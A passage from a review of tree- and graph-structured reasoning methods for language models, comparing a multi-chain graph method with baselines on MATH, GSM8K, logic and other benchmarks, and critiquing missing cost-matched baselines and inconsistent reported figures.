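Of these studies, the one by Yang and colleagues comes closest to refinement. In their method, the model first writes several solution chains for a problem, each from a prompt that suggests a different approach. It then checks every chain for errors, compares chains whose answers differ, finds where they diverge, and corrects the faulty section. Next, the method merges similar steps from all the chains into one graph and estimates each step's chance of being right.

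The harness combines these estimates. If step $i$ has an estimated chance $W_i$ and follows from parents $j_1, \dots, j_n$ in different chains, its cumulative chance is

$$P_i = W_i \left[1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 - P_{j_k})\right]$$

so the step succeeds if it is right itself and at least one parent is right. A step with $W_i = 0.9$ and one parent at 0.8 gets 0.72. A second parent at 0.6 raises this to 0.83. The harness returns the answer with the highest cumulative chance, which need not be the most common one. The formula treats the chains' mistakes as independent, although chains from one model often share them.

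The table gives results with GPT-4o-mini on five of the six benchmarks. Forest of Thought runs several trees, and Atom of Thoughts builds a graph from a single chain.

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | Logic (BBH) | Knowledge (MMLU-CF) | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 78.3 | 90.9 | 78.3 | 69.6 | 67.2 |
| Self-Refine | 78.7 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Vote over five chains | 81.8 | 92.0 | 83.4 | 71.1 | 66.2 |
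| Forest of Thought | 82.5 | 94.0 | 82.4 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| Atom of Thoughts | 83.6 | 95.0 | 86.0 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Multi-chain graph | 86.8 | 96.5 | 86.2 | 74.2 | 83.5 |

The multi-chain graph scored highest on every benchmark, but the table doesn't list calls or tokens. The method samples two approaches four times each, then uses more tokens to check, correct and merge the eight chains. The fairest baseline, a vote over as many chains as the same number of tokens could produce, is missing. On the logic questions, the graph beat a single chain by 7.9 points, but five independent chains already gained 5.1 of those points.

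The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the checking and correction, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 84.8% on the logic questions and from 74.7% to 73.0% on the knowledge questions. Without the graph, it fell to 84.3% and 73.6%. Each set had 1,000 questions, so these drops amount to 10 to 17 questions. Refinement seems to help a little, though the test removed the checking of each chain by itself and the comparison between chains together.

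In the same paper, the method solved all 95 Game of 24 puzzles with 7.3 calls each, while Forest of Thought solved 93.7% with 20.6. This result is less relevant to graphs than it sounds, because the method used two trees for this puzzle, one working forwards from the four numbers and the other backwards from 24. The search ends when the two meet, which saves the later steps. This approach suits problems with a known target, but a document has no such end point to work back from.

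### Explicit structures with reasoning models

A reasoning model already branches, checks and backtracks within its own chain, so an external tree or graph might only repeat that work. Huang leaves newer reasoning models to future work, while Yang and colleagues ran their multi-chain graph on two small OpenAI reasoning models.

| Model and task | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought prompt | Multi-chain graph |
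|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, MATH | 92.4 | 93.7 | 98.2 |
| o3-mini, logic | 91.1 | 92.9 | 97.5 |
| o3-mini, HotpotQA | 76.2 | 77.5 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 nano, MATH | 91.9 | 94.5 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5 nano, logic | 90.4 | 92.6 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5 nano, HotpotQA | 72.9 | 75.7 | 81.3 |

If these figures are right, the graph removed more than half of the remaining errors on MATH for both models. However, the paper's text contradicts them, giving o3-mini with the graph 93.2% on MATH, 73.1% on the logic questions and 81.6% on HotpotQA. The MATH score would be slightly below that of a plain chain, and the logic score almost 20 points below. The table also doesn't include a vote over several chains, so even its higher figures don't show how much of the gain came from the graph rather than from more attempts.

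AB-MCTS, the search over whole programs, provides somewhat better evidence. With o4-mini, it did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts. It could test each program against example pairs, which gave it feedback the model couldn't generate by thinking longer.

Mahila and colleagues compared two tree methods at equal token budgets, but their study doesn't settle the matter either, because it included neither a chain nor a reasoning model. On GSM8K, one method scored 56.6% with the 8-billion-parameter model and 23.7% with the 3-billion one, while the other scored 28.4% with the smaller model, so model size mattered more than the choice of tree.

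### Results by type of task

Only the multi-chain graph corrects existing answers as a standard step. The other methods build a solution once, though some backtrack. The table therefore applies mostly to building solutions step by step, but its last two rows draw on the searches over complete drafts. Comparisons of resource use are in tokens unless an entry gives another unit.

| Type of task | Best structure in the tests | Relative cost | Strength of evidence |
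|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | A chain; a graph sometimes adds a few points | Tree about 13 times a chain, graph about 16 times | Moderate that a tree doesn't help, mixed on graphs |
| Short puzzles that a program can check | Unclear, since trees, graphs and repeated guessing have all beaten a single chain | Tree about 5 times a chain and graph about 14 times in 2026 | Weak, with tree scores from 11% to 74% |
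| Questions that combine several passages | A chain with GPT-4o-mini, possibly a graph with larger models | Graph about 10 times a chain, tree about 29 times | Weak, with a common judge for only one model |
| Deduction from stated rules | A chain with both 70B-class models | Tree about 16 times a chain, graph about 48 times | Moderate, with gaps of 6 to 22 points but one main run |
| Look-ups in a knowledge graph | A tree, with no clear gain from merging | Up to 84 thoughts against 10 | Moderate for a tree over a short chain, none at equal cost |
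| Tasks that split into independent parts, such as sorting | A graph with GPT-3.5 | Similar to a tree or lower, far above a direct answer | Good for older models, weak for strong ones |
| Programs with tests | A tree of whole drafts or independent attempts | Equal numbers of calls | Moderate, with gains of at most about 3 points on programming problems |
| Repeated revision of prose | Unknown | A refinement loop needs fewer calls than a small tree | Very weak, with one 2023 test in which GPT-4 graded its own revisions |
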